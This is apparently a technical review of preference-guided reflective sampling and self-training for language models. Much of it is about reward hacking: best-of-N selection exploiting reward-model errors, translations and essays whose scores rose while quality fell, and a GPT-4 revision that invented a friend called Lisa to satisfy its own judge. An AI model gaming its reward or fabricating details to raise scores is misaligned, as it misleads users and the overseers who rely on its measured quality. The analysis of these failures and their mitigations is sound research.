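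In this example, drawing more samples still helps, because the highest-scoring of 128 responses has an expected quality of 1.83. Quality can fall when the reward model makes very large errors on a few responses. Suppose it scores 99% of responses exactly right, and their quality is normally distributed as before. The other 1% have a flaw that it scores as a strength, so they have a quality of −1 but a reward of 4.

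| Samples | Chance that a flawed response wins | Average measured reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| 8 | 8% | 1.62 | 1.24 |
| 16 | 15% | 2.10 | 1.36 |
| 32 | 28% | 2.60 | 1.23 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.13 | 0.76 |
| 128 | 72% | 3.61 | −0.01 |

As more responses are sampled, the measured reward keeps rising, but quality peaks at around 16 samples. The highest-scoring response out of 128 is no better than one picked at random, even though this reward model ranks over 98% of pairs correctly.

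Training on the selected responses can make the problem much worse. After one round of best-of-16, 15% of the new training responses would have the flaw. If the policy learned to produce flawed responses that often, best-of-16 would select one for 92% of prompts in the next round. Ye and Ng's training set also contains the original conversations, which should slow the increase.

### Translations that scored higher and got worse

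The most direct evidence comes from the follow-up paper on TOA, the search method that uses several language models. Ye and colleagues had five large models translate 200 Chinese test samples into English, generating 80 to 1,280 translations of each. A scoring model called KIWI guided the search and picked the final translation, which a larger model, KIWI-XXL, then rescored. As computation increased, the KIWI score rose steadily, while the KIWI-XXL score rose and then fell. Ye and colleagues call this reward hacking and report the same problem with PRS, although TOA remained the best method overall.

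No people rated the translations, so the evidence for the decline is only as reliable as KIWI-XXL's scores. The two scorers belong to the same family and may share some errors, in which case true quality could have started falling earlier than KIWI-XXL's scores did. KIWI-XXL also gave the test sets' reference translations an average of 80.1, below the 83.7 for PRS with Llama-3.1-70B. The models' translations may be better than the references, or KIWI-XXL may be biased toward machine translations.

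At 160 samples, PRS still seems to have been better than plain sampling. Ye and colleagues used a third scorer, MetricX, which compares a translation with the reference and gives lower scores to better translations. PRS improved the MetricX score from 1.57 to 1.36 with Llama-3.1-70B and from 1.55 to 1.41 with Mistral-Large. Ye and Ng's training loop used only 16 samples per prompt, so it optimized much less against the reward model. But a less accurate reward model could start to fail at far fewer samples, so the translation results can't show that 16 is safe.

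### Essays revised to please their own judge

Revising a text can raise its score without improving it, even when nothing selects among several versions. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One language model acted as the judge, scoring an essay from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements, and also as the author, rewriting the essay using the scores and suggestions. In both roles it used a written rubric that covered style, depth, detail and conventions such as grammar.

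Pan and colleagues ran five rounds of this with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4. They then paid 23 people with a background in the humanities to rate the essays by the same rubric. Three people rated each version, and nobody rated two versions from the same series.

GPT-3.5 and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, GPT-3.5's scores climbed well above the human ones and stayed high, even when the human scores fell in the last round. The human scores improved steadily only for grammar and punctuation. Their scores on the other parts of the rubric leveled off after one revision or fell in the last few rounds.

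In one of the printed examples, it took little to raise an essay's scores. GPT-3.5 gave the original essay, about leading a school choral speaking team, a 5 for detail. The first revision reworded most of the sentences but added no new events, and it scored 8 for detail. A later revision added two sentences about the importance of trust, and the score for depth rose from 7 to 9.

The gap was smaller with GPT-4, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. GPT-4 had a different problem in one college application essay about happiness, where it apparently made up a friend. Its feedback as the judge was to add more personal anecdotes, and the next version included a story about a lawyer friend called Lisa. The scores for style, depth, detail and originality then all went from 9 to 10.

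With GPT-3.5, the gap between the model's scores and the human scores appeared when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was larger when both saw three than when both saw one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A separate GPT-3.5 judge that scored each version without seeing earlier dialogue gave scores close to the human raters'. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way.

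This is fairly reassuring for PRS, because its reward model scores each response without seeing the earlier draft or the policy's feedback on it. However, Pan and colleagues generated one revision per round and always kept it, while PRS generates several and picks the one with the highest score. This adds a selection effect that their experiment didn't have.

### Length and style

Length bias is a systematic error that PRS could easily amplify. The common preference specifies detailed responses, UltraRM-13B gives them high scores, and AlpacaEval's judge favors long ones. When Ye and Ng introduce the common preference, they cite earlier research in which more detailed responses did better on tests like AlpacaEval. A padded response could do well at every stage because no stage measures whether the user wanted the padding.

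The risk seems smaller when the prompt doesn't ask for detail. In Ye and colleagues' AlpacaEval test, the reward model ArmoRM-Llama3-8B picked the best of 160 responses for each method. With Llama-3.1-70B, the responses from PRS were about 4% longer than those from plain sampling, and with Mistral-Large they were about 1% shorter.

Length mattered more for another method in the same test, Mixture-of-Agents, in which each model reads responses from all the models before writing a new one. Its final responses were 28% longer than TOA's. It beat TOA by 4.3 points without the length correction and lost by 8.1 points with it.

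Ye and Ng also used ArmoRM to select responses in their best-of-16 and best-of-32 tests, so its accuracy matters for the evidence on PRS. *ReflectRM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ArmoRM scored 90.4% on RewardBench, which covers general human preferences, but only 69.3% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can tell substance from style. On 16,000 pairs of responses from ordinary user conversations, it agreed with the human choice 60.6% of the time, when guessing would get 50%. Even an excellent reward model would fall well short of 100%, because people disagree with one another about such pairs, but 60.6% still leaves plenty of room for errors that selection could exploit.

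### Judging one's own revisions

A model may also favor its own text. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *SPAR*, trained a model to revise responses that broke an instruction and to judge whether the revisions followed it. On a test set of 200 responses, the model passed 90.5% of its own revisions, but GPT-4o passed only 79.0% of them.

The model seems to be lenient only with text from the same version of itself. It passed 71.0% of GPT-4o-Mini's revisions, while GPT-4o passed 79.0%. On revisions by the model's previous version, the two pass rates were close, at 76.0% for the model and 74.5% for GPT-4o. One likely reason for the leniency is that a model that misreads an instruction when revising will misread it again when judging.

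GPT-4o isn't a perfect judge either, and it could be biased toward GPT-4o-Mini, which comes from the same company. But the 11.5-point gap on the trained model's own revisions is too large to be chance. The trained model's score on LLMBar, a benchmark that includes deliberately misleading responses, is also a reason to distrust the 90.5%. The model correctly judged whether a response followed the instruction in 68.3% of cases.

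PRS uses a separate reward model, which avoids the most obvious form of this bias. But the reward model, UltraRM-13B, and the policy in Ye and Ng's training loop were both fine-tuned from Llama-2-13B, so they could make some of the same mistakes.

The summarization test had no independent judge. Ye and Ng lacked a reward model for summaries, so they used ROUGE both as the reward and to evaluate the trained policy on other articles. The evaluation measures whether the policy learned to write summaries that share more words with the references. It can't detect reward hacking, because a summary that repeated the right words but misrepresented the article would score well both times.

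### Adding a second judge

A developer can check for reward hacking by scoring the selected responses with a model that wasn't used to select them, as Ye and colleagues did with KIWI-XXL. If the two models' scores start to move in opposite directions, the developer should stop adding samples.

The second judge could also make the final choice, but this would help PRS less than plain sampling. Suppose the first reward model picks the only flawed draft out of eight to revise. The second judge then has seven sound drafts to choose from, plus eight revisions of the flawed one. With plain sampling, it would have had up to 15 sound responses. A second judge is more useful in PRS if it also helps choose which draft to revise.

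Averaging several reward models reduces the errors they don't share. In the example where quality and error vary equally, averaging two models with independent errors raises the expected quality of the best of 16 from 1.25 to 1.44. If the two models share half of their error variance, quality reaches only 1.33, and adding more models with the same shared error could never raise it above 1.44. Reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences probably share much of their error.

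For rare but large errors, taking the lower of two reward models' scores works better than averaging them. In the example with the 1% flaw, a flawed response would win only if both models overrated it. If each model independently overrated 1% of responses, both would overrate one response in 10,000.

Developers can also look for a better reward model. ReflectRM, which Qin and colleagues built on Qwen3, writes an analysis of two responses before choosing between them. It is also trained to pick the sounder of two analyses of the same pair. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 82.7% on RM-Bench, compared with ArmoRM's 69.3%, but on the pairs from ordinary user conversations it scored 64.0% to ArmoRM's 60.6%. So it is much better at ignoring style but only slightly better at predicting what users prefer. Much of the improvement comes from the newer base model, since Qwen3-8B scored 78.5% and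 62.9% on these benchmarks before the extra training.

This kind of judge has to generate a lot of text. For each pair of responses, ReflectRM writes eight analyses, then compares the one with the highest confidence against each of the other seven, which makes 15 pieces of text per decision. Finding the best of 16 responses in a knockout would take 15 decisions and 225 pieces of text, far more than PRS itself generates. It would be more practical to use ReflectRM for a single decision, such as whether the best revision is better than the best draft.

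### Selecting less aggressively

If strong selection exploits the reward model's errors, one remedy is to select less strongly, most simply by drawing fewer samples. Khalaf and colleagues present a theorem that, for best-of-N and related methods, true quality either moves in one direction as selection gets stronger or reverses exactly once. If this is right, a developer who finds a peak doesn't need to look for another. The theorem covers any bounded measure of quality, which seems too broad. If quality rose and fell repeatedly as the measured reward increased, it could also have several peaks as selection got stronger. A single peak is still plausible when quality rises with the reward for most responses and falls only among the highest scores.

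Another option is to keep the number of samples but choose among them less strictly. Soft best-of-N picks response $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}}$$

where a large $\lambda$ almost always picks the highest reward and a $\lambda$ near zero picks at random. Suppose three responses have rewards of 4, 2 and 1, and the first is overrated. With $\lambda = 1$, the method picks it 84% of the time. With $\lambda = 0.25$, it does so only 48% of the time, but it picks the lowest-scoring response 23% of the time. Softer selection limits the damage from bad scores by making less use of good ones.

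Khalaf and colleagues also propose a version that draws the number of samples from a Poisson distribution, which leaves only one setting to adjust. They introduce an algorithm, HedgeTune, to choose this setting, and report that it reduces reward hacking with little extra computation. But HedgeTune needs true quality scores for some of the responses, so a developer would first have to have people or a trusted judge rate them.

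Theorists disagree about whether best-of-N needs replacing at all. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure a reward model's error by how often it misranks two ordinary responses from the model being sampled:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}(\hat r) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,|\phi_{\hat r}(y,y') - \phi_{r^*}(y,y')|\,\big]$$

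Here $\hat r$ is the learned reward and $r^*$ the true one. The function $\phi_r(y,y')$ equals 1 if $y$ has the higher reward, 0 if $y'$ does, and ½ if they tie. Sriraman and Block prove that when this error is small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate. They show that best-of-N is still vulnerable to reward hacking when N is too large. This fits the example with the 1% flaw, where the error is only 1.7% but 128 samples are far too many.

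Huang and colleagues (a different group from the one that tested self-correction) had earlier found best-of-N suboptimal when measured by average true reward instead of win rate, and they proposed a more complicated method. Sriraman and Block report that well-tuned best-of-N mostly did better than that method in practice. But the choice of measure matters when some mistakes are much worse than others. A win rate counts a slightly clumsy response and a dangerous one as one loss each, while an average can give the dangerous one more weight.

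Sriraman and Block propose their own variant, which penalizes responses that are unlikely under ordinary sampling, and prove that its performance doesn't decline as N grows. Their proofs assume independent samples from a single model, and PRS breaks that assumption because its revisions depend on a draft. A reward model that ranks drafts accurately may be less accurate on revisions, so a developer would have to test it on both.

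### Criteria that a program can check

A program can check some requirements without a reward model. Cheng and colleagues tested their models partly on IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with requirements of this kind, such as using a keyword a certain number of times or staying within a word limit. A response can't pass these checks by sounding good. Pan and colleagues' results also suggest that clear rules help, because the model's scores agreed best with human scores on grammar and punctuation, the most rule-bound part of their rubric.

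PRS could use a program to reject responses before the reward model scores them. For news summaries, the program could remove anything longer than three sentences. For a user who wants a short response, it could enforce a word limit, so that the reward model's bias toward detail would only affect the choice among short responses.

Programs can check only what someone thought to specify, so a policy can meet the specification without giving the user what they wanted. For example, a program that checks whether a response includes references would pass one that cites articles that don't exist. A stricter program could look up each title, but someone would still have to read the article to find out whether it supports the claim.

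## What training on the selected responses achieves

After training, the policy normally answers each request once, without drafts, feedback or a reward model to choose between attempts. Training on high-reward responses is therefore useful only if the policy learns to write comparable ones on its first try.

### What the policy trains on

Ye and Ng get one or two training examples from each prompt by comparing the best of the eight drafts, $y_0^*$, with the best of the eight revisions, $y_1^*$. If $y_1^*$ has the higher reward, it enters the training set as the response to the question $x$ with the stated preference $z$. It is also the response in a second example, which trains the model to revise and has $x$, $z$, $y_0^*$ and the feedback $f$ as its input. Otherwise, $y_0^*$ becomes the response to $x$ and $z$, and no revision example is added.

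The policy then minimizes a loss with three terms:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mathcal{L}(\theta) ={}& \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}_0}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \\
&+ \mathbb{E}_{(x,z,y^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z)\big] \\
&+ \mathbb{E}_{(x,z,y_0^*,f,y_1^*)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y_1^* \mid x, z, y_0^*, f)\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

The first term covers the original conversations, $\mathcal{D}_0$. The second covers the best response to each prompt, $y^*$, from all rounds so far, and the third covers the successful revisions from those same rounds. Each term is the ordinary SFT loss, and only the contents of the prompt differ.

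When $y^*$ is a revision, the policy wrote it with a draft and a criticism in the prompt. The second term trains the policy to produce the same text from the question and the preference alone. The third term trains a skill that the next round of sampling relies on, though users may never need it.

The third term probably acts mostly on the tokens that the revision changed. The policy may already give each token copied from the draft a probability of 0.99, and such a token adds only 0.01 to the loss, whereas a new token with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3.

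Because the SFT loss does not use rewards, a revision that scores a hundredth of a point above its draft counts as much as one that fixed every fault. The training set will therefore include some revisions that scored higher only because of an error in the reward model.

### Three rounds with Llama-2-13B

For the three rounds of training described in the first section, Ye and Ng used LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains small matrices added to them. They tested the resulting policies on the first version of AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each response with one from davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. They also compared the policies with ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 200 of the prompts. The table gives win rates in percent, and $z$ is the common preference for detailed, in-depth responses.

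| Samples used for training | $z$ in test prompt | Against davinci-003 | Against ChatGPT | Against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 79.61 | 51.26 | 22.11 |
| Plain | No | 80.40 | 49.75 | 23.37 |
| Plain | Yes | 82.60 | 59.05 | 30.81 |
| Preference-conditioned | Yes | 85.07 | 64.32 | 39.20 |
| PRS | Yes | 86.89 | 72.36 | 43.22 |

The policy trained with PRS scores 6.5 points higher against davinci-003 than the one trained with plain sampling and no stated preference $z$. Most of this gain comes from stating the preference. Adding $z$ to the test prompt raises the score of the policy trained without it by 2.2 points, training with preferences in the prompt adds another 2.5, and revision adds the remaining 1.8.

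With 805 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 86% is about 1.2 points, so a difference of 1.8 could easily be chance. Revision added more against the stronger baselines, 8.0 points against ChatGPT and 4.0 against GPT-4, but with 200 prompts the standard error of each win rate is over 3 points. All three comparisons favor PRS, but they share prompts and a judge, so they aren't independent. A modest benefit from revision seems likely, but these results are too imprecise to estimate its size well.

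Some of the gain from revision may also come from the judge scoring longer responses higher. This version of AlpacaEval doesn't correct for length, and the policy trained on PRS samples wrote the longest responses when asked to be thorough.

Another comparison is more favorable to the training loop in general. Ye and Ng also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca-GPT4 prompts, together with the conversations. Given $z$ at test time, this model won 80.6% of comparisons with davinci-003 and 17.6% of those with GPT-4. The policy trained on its own best plain samples won 82.6% and 30.8%. Training a model on the best of its own responses can evidently improve it more than training it on a stronger model's answers, at least when GPT-4 is the judge and the reward model was trained on GPT-4's preferences.

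The trained policy was competitive with other Llama-2-13B models of its time. UltraLM-13B, trained with an online reinforcement learning method called PPO, scored 86.3%, about the same as the PRS-trained policy. But in direct comparisons, the policy didn't beat Mistral-7B-v0.2, a newer model about half its size.

### Later rounds

Training on plain samples stopped improving the policy after one round, while preference-conditioned sampling and PRS both kept improving it for three. Ye and Ng attribute this to the plain samples' lower quality. A policy trained on weaker responses can get worse and then generate even weaker responses for the next round. Since preference-conditioned sampling also kept improving the policy, stating a preference was enough to sustain improvement for three rounds.

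Training on revision examples did raise the rewards of later samples. When Ye and Ng left out the third term of the loss and continued to sample with PRS, rewards were lower, and they fell from the third round on. However, this test measured the best of 16 samples in a process that includes revising. It's good evidence that practice at revising makes the policy a better source of training data, but it doesn't show whether the policy's single responses improved.

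The summarization results are statistically firmer. Ye and Ng trained for one round on 2,500 news articles, keeping the best of 64 summaries of each, and tested on 1,000 other articles. PRS scored 29.02 on ROUGE, against 28.35 for preference-conditioned sampling, when training started from Llama-2-13B without fine-tuning, and 28.99 against 28.47 when it started from the version fine-tuned on conversations. Each score is an average over five runs, and PRS's lead was significant at the 1% level in both cases.

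Before this round, the fine-tuned version scored 26.80 with the keywords in the prompt. Preference-conditioned training added 1.67 points, and revision added another 0.52. Because ROUGE was also used to choose the training summaries, the higher score doesn't necessarily mean the summaries are better.

### How much a single response keeps

The follow-up paper on TOA tested PRS as a source of training data for newer models. Ye and colleagues took about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, generated 160 responses to each, kept the one that ArmoRM scored highest, and used it for SFT. They did this for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct. The AlpacaEval figures are for the benchmark's second version.

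| Training data | Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | Qwen2-7B, length-controlled | Qwen2-7B, uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 19.7 | 21.2 | 19.5 |
| Plain | 25.3 | 21.7 | 25.0 | 23.4 |
| PRS | 30.4 | 24.4 | 27.1 | 22.6 |
| Plain, four models | 28.6 | 24.9 | 20.2 | 19.4 |
| Refinement passed between models | 34.0 | 21.9 | 25.9 | 22.9 |
| TOA | 34.0 | 27.5 | 28.3 | 25.6 |
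| TOA with DPO | 52.2 | 39.2 | 34.4 | 50.5 |

For Llama-3-8B, training on PRS samples raised the length-controlled win rate by 5.6 points, compared with 0.5 for plain samples. This difference is more than twice its standard error, so it is the best evidence that PRS samples can be better training data. On Arena-Hard, PRS led by 2.7 points, about one standard error.

In the Llama experiment, both the plain and the PRS samples came from Llama-3.1-8B, a newer version of the model being trained, so it wasn't quite self-training. Qwen2-7B learned from its own samples, and gained 3.8 points from plain sampling and 5.9 from PRS with the length correction. Without the correction, PRS scored slightly lower than plain sampling. PRS had a large advantage on Llama, but its advantage on Qwen2-7B could be noise.

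The wording of the revision prompt may also explain part of PRS's advantage. The prompt that Ye and colleagues list for general requests includes instructions to improve accuracy, coherence and reliability, with a focus on conciseness and clarity. Plain sampling has no such instructions. If the PRS samples came from this prompt, the experiment does not separate the effect of revising from the effect of naming the wanted qualities. Kamoi and colleagues found the same problem in earlier research on self-correction.

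Training on selected responses achieved only part of the gain that came from selecting responses at the time of use. In Ye and Ng's benchmark tests, submitting the best of 16 plain responses raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate by 8.1 points, while training on the best of 160 plain responses raised it by half a point. With PRS, selecting from 16 at the time of use added 12.2 points, and training on the best of 160 added 5.6. The comparison is rough because these experiments used different prompts and, for the training data, a different version of Llama. But a service that trains the policy to avoid sampling many responses for every request may give up more than half of the improvement.

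The TOA results extend the findings on PRS to other models. They aren't an independent replication, because Hai Ye and Hwee Tou Ng wrote both papers, with two more co-authors on the TOA paper.

### SFT or DPO

Changing the training objective made a bigger difference than changing the sampling method. With SFT, Llama-3-8B scored 8.7 points higher when trained on TOA's data than on plain samples. Training on the TOA data with DPO instead of SFT added another 18.2 points. For DPO, Ye and colleagues paired the highest-reward response to each prompt with the one ranked 30th out of 160, so the model also learned from responses that were discarded for SFT. They chose the 30th rank after testing different ranks.

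Most of this gain is possible without a more elaborate sampling method. Ye and colleagues quote earlier results for the same model trained on other data, in which DPO reached 48.2% and SimPO, a variant that needs no reference copy of the policy, reached 53.7%. With the length correction, TOA's 52.2% is below SimPO's result, but TOA had a higher uncorrected win rate and Arena-Hard score.

Ye and colleagues ran DPO only on TOA's responses, so it's unclear how much of PRS's advantage over plain sampling would remain with DPO, which also uses the rejected responses.

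In the Qwen results, DPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 6.1 points compared with SFT on TOA data, but it raised the uncorrected win rate by 24.9 points. This gap suggests the policy learned to write much longer responses, which is a reason to be careful with DPO. On Llama-3-8B, the two win rates were much closer, at 52.2% and 55.8%.

### Revisions as preference pairs

PRS trains only on the selected responses, but a revision and the response it came from also make a natural pair for DPO. The two differ mainly in what the revision changed, so the policy can learn from that change with little interference from other differences.

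The DPO loss from the first section depends on $g_\theta(y_w) - g_\theta(y_l)$, where each $g_\theta$ is a sum over the tokens of a response. If two responses start with the same 400 tokens, those tokens contribute equally to both sums and cancel, so the loss depends only on the tokens after them. Words that both responses share after the first difference don't cancel exactly, because the text before them differs, but they should nearly cancel if one response is a light revision of the other.

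Cheng and colleagues give an example in *SPaR*. A user asks for a story that ends with the sentence "The devil is in the details." One independent sample might tell Little Red Riding Hood and leave out the sentence, while another tells Hansel and Gretel and includes it. DPO would then raise the probability of hundreds of tokens about Hansel and Gretel relative to hundreds about Little Red Riding Hood. If a revision instead keeps the first story and corrects its ending, the model has only the ending to learn from.

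SPaR generates such pairs with two copies of a model, an actor that responds and a refiner that judges and revises. It works in four steps:

1. The actor writes several responses to an instruction, and the refiner judges each one five times. A majority vote decides whether the response followed the instruction.
2. The refiner takes a response that failed and writes several revisions of it, using its own explanation of what went wrong.
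3. If one of the revisions passes, the search stops. Otherwise, the refiner revises the failed revisions, and so on within a budget of 15 attempts. The search needed about 3.7 on average.
4. The actor trains with DPO on pairs of a failed response and its corrected version. The refiner trains with SFT on its successful revisions and on the judgments that agreed with the majority.

SPaR starts from responses that break an instruction and repairs them, while PRS starts from the best response it has and tries to improve it. A pass-or-fail judgment suits explicit instructions, but it wouldn't help choose between two acceptable essays.

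### Testing the explanation

Cheng and colleagues ran two synthetic tests to check whether irrelevant differences interfere with learning. In one, the model had to write a letter a given number of times, in either upper or lower case. The rejected responses were all lowercase. When the correct responses were uppercase, the model quickly learned to write capitals but got the count right less often than a model trained on all-lowercase pairs.

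That test makes the problem look worse than it usually is, because every pair had the same irrelevant difference. With independent samples, such differences should partly average out over thousands of pairs. The second test is closer to ordinary sampling. The model had to start a story with one given sentence and end it with another, and the correct response told either the same story as the rejected response or a different one. Training on pairs with the same story improved the model, while training on pairs with different stories made it worse than before training.

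In the full experiment, three rounds of SPaR raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average on IFEval, where a program checks the responses, from 77.9% to 81.8%. On FollowBench, which includes more subjective requirements such as style, its score rose from 63.5 to 68.8. Before the first round, the smaller models had been trained on GPT-4o-Mini's responses and judgments, so their gains weren't purely from self-training. Llama-3-70B also improved without this training, from 83.4% to 86.1% on IFEval and from 70.8 to 74.3 on FollowBench.

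Leaving out the refinement data lowered scores by 3.1 points on FollowBench and 2.6 points on IFEval's strictest measure, which requires a response to satisfy every requirement in the prompt. The remaining training still raised the model's strict IFEval score by 2.0 points from its starting level, but lowered its FollowBench score by 1.1 points. With 541 prompts in IFEval, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so the combined pattern is more persuasive than either figure alone.

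Training on the contrast with failed responses also seems to help. Cheng and colleagues compared SPaR with SELF, a method that trains on corrected responses without using the failures as rejected examples. SELF scored 80.4% on IFEval and 64.8 on FollowBench, compared with SPaR's 81.8% and 68.8. The PRS loss may be limited in a similar way, since it uses the losing draft only as part of a prompt.

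Natural pairs are much less clean than the synthetic ones. On a measure of text similarity, SPaR's pairs averaged 0.90, compared with 0.85 for pairs of independent samples. The average doesn't show whether the remaining differences affect the quality of the response, but a refiner clearly changes more than it has to.

### Would PRS pairs work?

The best draft in PRS and a revision that beat it already form a pair, and Ye and Ng suggest combining PRS with DPO. But both responses are good, so it's harder to be sure which is better. In the previous section's example, quality and the reward model's error vary equally and independently. If two responses from that example differ in reward by 0.6 standard deviations, the higher-scoring one is truly better about 66% of the time. TOA used the best and 30th of 160 responses for DPO. In the same example, those would be about 1.8 standard deviations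 apart, and the higher-scoring one would be truly better 89% of the time.

The first figure is probably too pessimistic for a light revision. If the reward model overrates the draft for being a list, it will overrate a revised list by about the same amount, and the error cancels when it compares the two. A pair with a small difference can therefore be easier to judge than its scores suggest. But the change itself may exploit the reward model. If a revision adds only a confident opening and the reward model prefers it, DPO would train the model specifically to write confident openings.

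### Refining an existing dataset

Developers can also revise responses they already have. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used one language model both to improve answers from public datasets and to judge each revision against the previous answer. If the judge preferred the revision, the model revised it again, up to a limit of ten revisions. Otherwise, the process stopped. This produced a chain of answers in order of preference, but the paper used SFT on the last answer in each chain rather than DPO on the pairs.

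They applied the method to TULU, a large collection of instructions with answers, and fine-tuned two Llama models on the original or the revised answers. The table gives win rates in percent.

| Model | Training answers | AlpacaEval, first version | AlpacaEval, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 70.5 | 24.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 79.3 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Revised | 84.8 | 37.5 |
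| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 85.1 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Original | 88.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Revised | 90.5 | 54.3 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for the larger model's revised training set, 91.8% and 53.0%. GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Claude also preferred the models trained on revised answers in direct comparisons, by 62% to 72%. The Llama judge gave the highest figure for both models, but it may have been biased toward its own style, since a Llama model had also written and chosen the revisions.

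These results don't show whether the improvement came from revising the responses or from using a stronger model to write them. The paper names Llama-3.3-70B as an example of the model that refines and judges. If the experiments used it here, the 8B model was trained on text from a much larger one, and might have improved just as much from the larger model's first attempts. A fair test would also fine-tune on those first attempts. Cayir and colleagues compared the answers directly, and GPT-4 preferred the refined answer to the best of ten new ones 98.4% of the time, but they didn't fine-tune a model on the best-of-ten answers.

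The judge was also much less reliable near the end of a chain. When Cayir and colleagues repeated its decisions with the answers in random order, the result matched the original decision every time for the first revision, but only about 80% of the time by the fourth. The choice between the last accepted answer and the rejected one after it was close to random. A wrong decision there may not matter much if the two answers are equally good, but preference pairs taken from late in a chain would include many labels that are little better than random.

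### Showing each response during training

A policy can also learn from an alternative response without generating any revisions. Li, Lan and Qi (2025), in *InSPO*, start with ordinary preference pairs and put each response in the prompt for the other. For DPO, the loss becomes

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

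The first fraction rewards the policy for writing the better response after reading the worse one, and the second penalizes it for the reverse. The third term of the PRS loss works much like the first fraction, but without feedback. When in use, the policy receives only the question.

Li, Lan and Qi prove that the best policy that is given an alternative response is at least as good as the best one that isn't, which must be true because a policy can always ignore the alternative. They also show that the alternative brings no advantage when people's preferences depend only on the difference between the two responses' separate scores, as the standard reward model formula assumes. The theorem covers only a policy that still has the alternative when it responds, so whether the benefit remains without it is an empirical question.

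The results are mixed. On Mistral-7B, InSPO raised DPO's length-controlled win rate from 26.8% to 29.9%. On Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled win rate stayed at 40.3%, while the uncorrected rate rose from 37.9% to 41.1%. With SimPO on Llama-3-8B, the length-controlled rate stayed at 44.5% and the uncorrected rate rose by 6.1 points. Longer responses are the obvious explanation for the rise in only the uncorrected rates. On Arena-Hard, InSPO improved on DPO by 7.6 points for Mistral and 2.7 for Llama, but these scores weren't corrected for style.

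Averaging the new loss with the ordinary DPO loss worked better on Llama-3-8B, with a length-controlled win rate of 44.1%. This may be because half of the training then used the same kind of prompt as the test. PRS similarly trains on the best response both with and without the draft in the prompt.

Some of the improvement may come from differences in training. Li, Lan and Qi trained their own models but took the baseline results from publicly released models. Their DPO baseline for Llama-3-8B scored 7.9 points below the DPO result that Ye and colleagues quote, even though both trace back to the same earlier work on SimPO. The training data presumably differed. That gap is larger than TOA's 4.0-point lead over the published DPO result, so a comparison between single DPO runs is weak evidence about the sampling method.

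### Learning from revisions while sampling

PRS finishes sampling for a whole round before it retrains the policy. Newer methods update the policy continuously, and revisions can be particularly useful in these methods when the policy keeps failing. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common online method, draws several answers to a question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers all score 0, the average is also 0 and the policy learns nothing. If a criticism then leads to one correct revision that scores 1, the average of the five answers is 0.2. The revision is 0.8 above that average and the failed answers are 0.2 below it, so training can favor the revision.

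*Critique-GRPO* (2025) uses this approach. A rule-based or model-based reward system critiques the policy's first answers, and the policy revises them. Training then uses the first answers and the revisions together, with extra weight on correct revisions and a penalty for incorrect ones.

Even when a model is given the right answer, it may not revise its solution well. A useful criticism may also have to explain where the solution went wrong. In one of the paper's tests, a model that had already gone through reinforcement learning failed all four attempts at 29% of the questions. The researchers then told it that its solution was wrong and gave it the correct answer. Only 2% of its revisions were correct, and they solved 7% of the failed questions.

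After producing a correct revision, the policy still has to learn to answer correctly on the first attempt. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) uses self-distillation, in which the policy that has read the feedback serves as a teacher for the same policy without it. The second term of the PRS loss is a simple form of self-distillation, since the policy wrote the revision with feedback in the prompt and learns to write it without feedback.

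The 2026 method can correct for the fact that revisions come from a different prompt. In the basic version of this correction, each revision $y$ gets a weight of

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x, y_0, f)}$$

which is its probability without the draft and feedback divided by its probability with them. This gives an unbiased estimate of how to improve the first answer. But suppose each token of a 400-token revision is 2% less likely without the feedback. The weight is then $0.98^{400}$, or about 0.0003, and the policy learns almost nothing from exactly the kind of revision it couldn't have written alone. PRS leaves out the correction and imitates every successful revision equally. That makes better use of unlikely revisions, but the policy is no longer directly maximizing its expected reward.

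Self-distillation can also give feedback on individual tokens. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (2026) explains that the student and teacher are the same model, but the student is given only the question, while the teacher is also given additional context. Both assign a probability to each token of the student's answer. If a program fails because of one wrong variable name, a teacher given the error message should assign that name a much lower probability than the student did, and similar probabilities to most of the other tokens. GRPO would give every token in the program the same penalty.

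*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) develops this idea into a method called self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). It reports that the teacher improves during training and that the method works better with stronger models. The second finding makes sense because a model can only learn from itself this way if it can use feedback. For the same reason, the 7- to 13-billion-parameter models in the original PRS experiments may have gained less from revision than newer models would.

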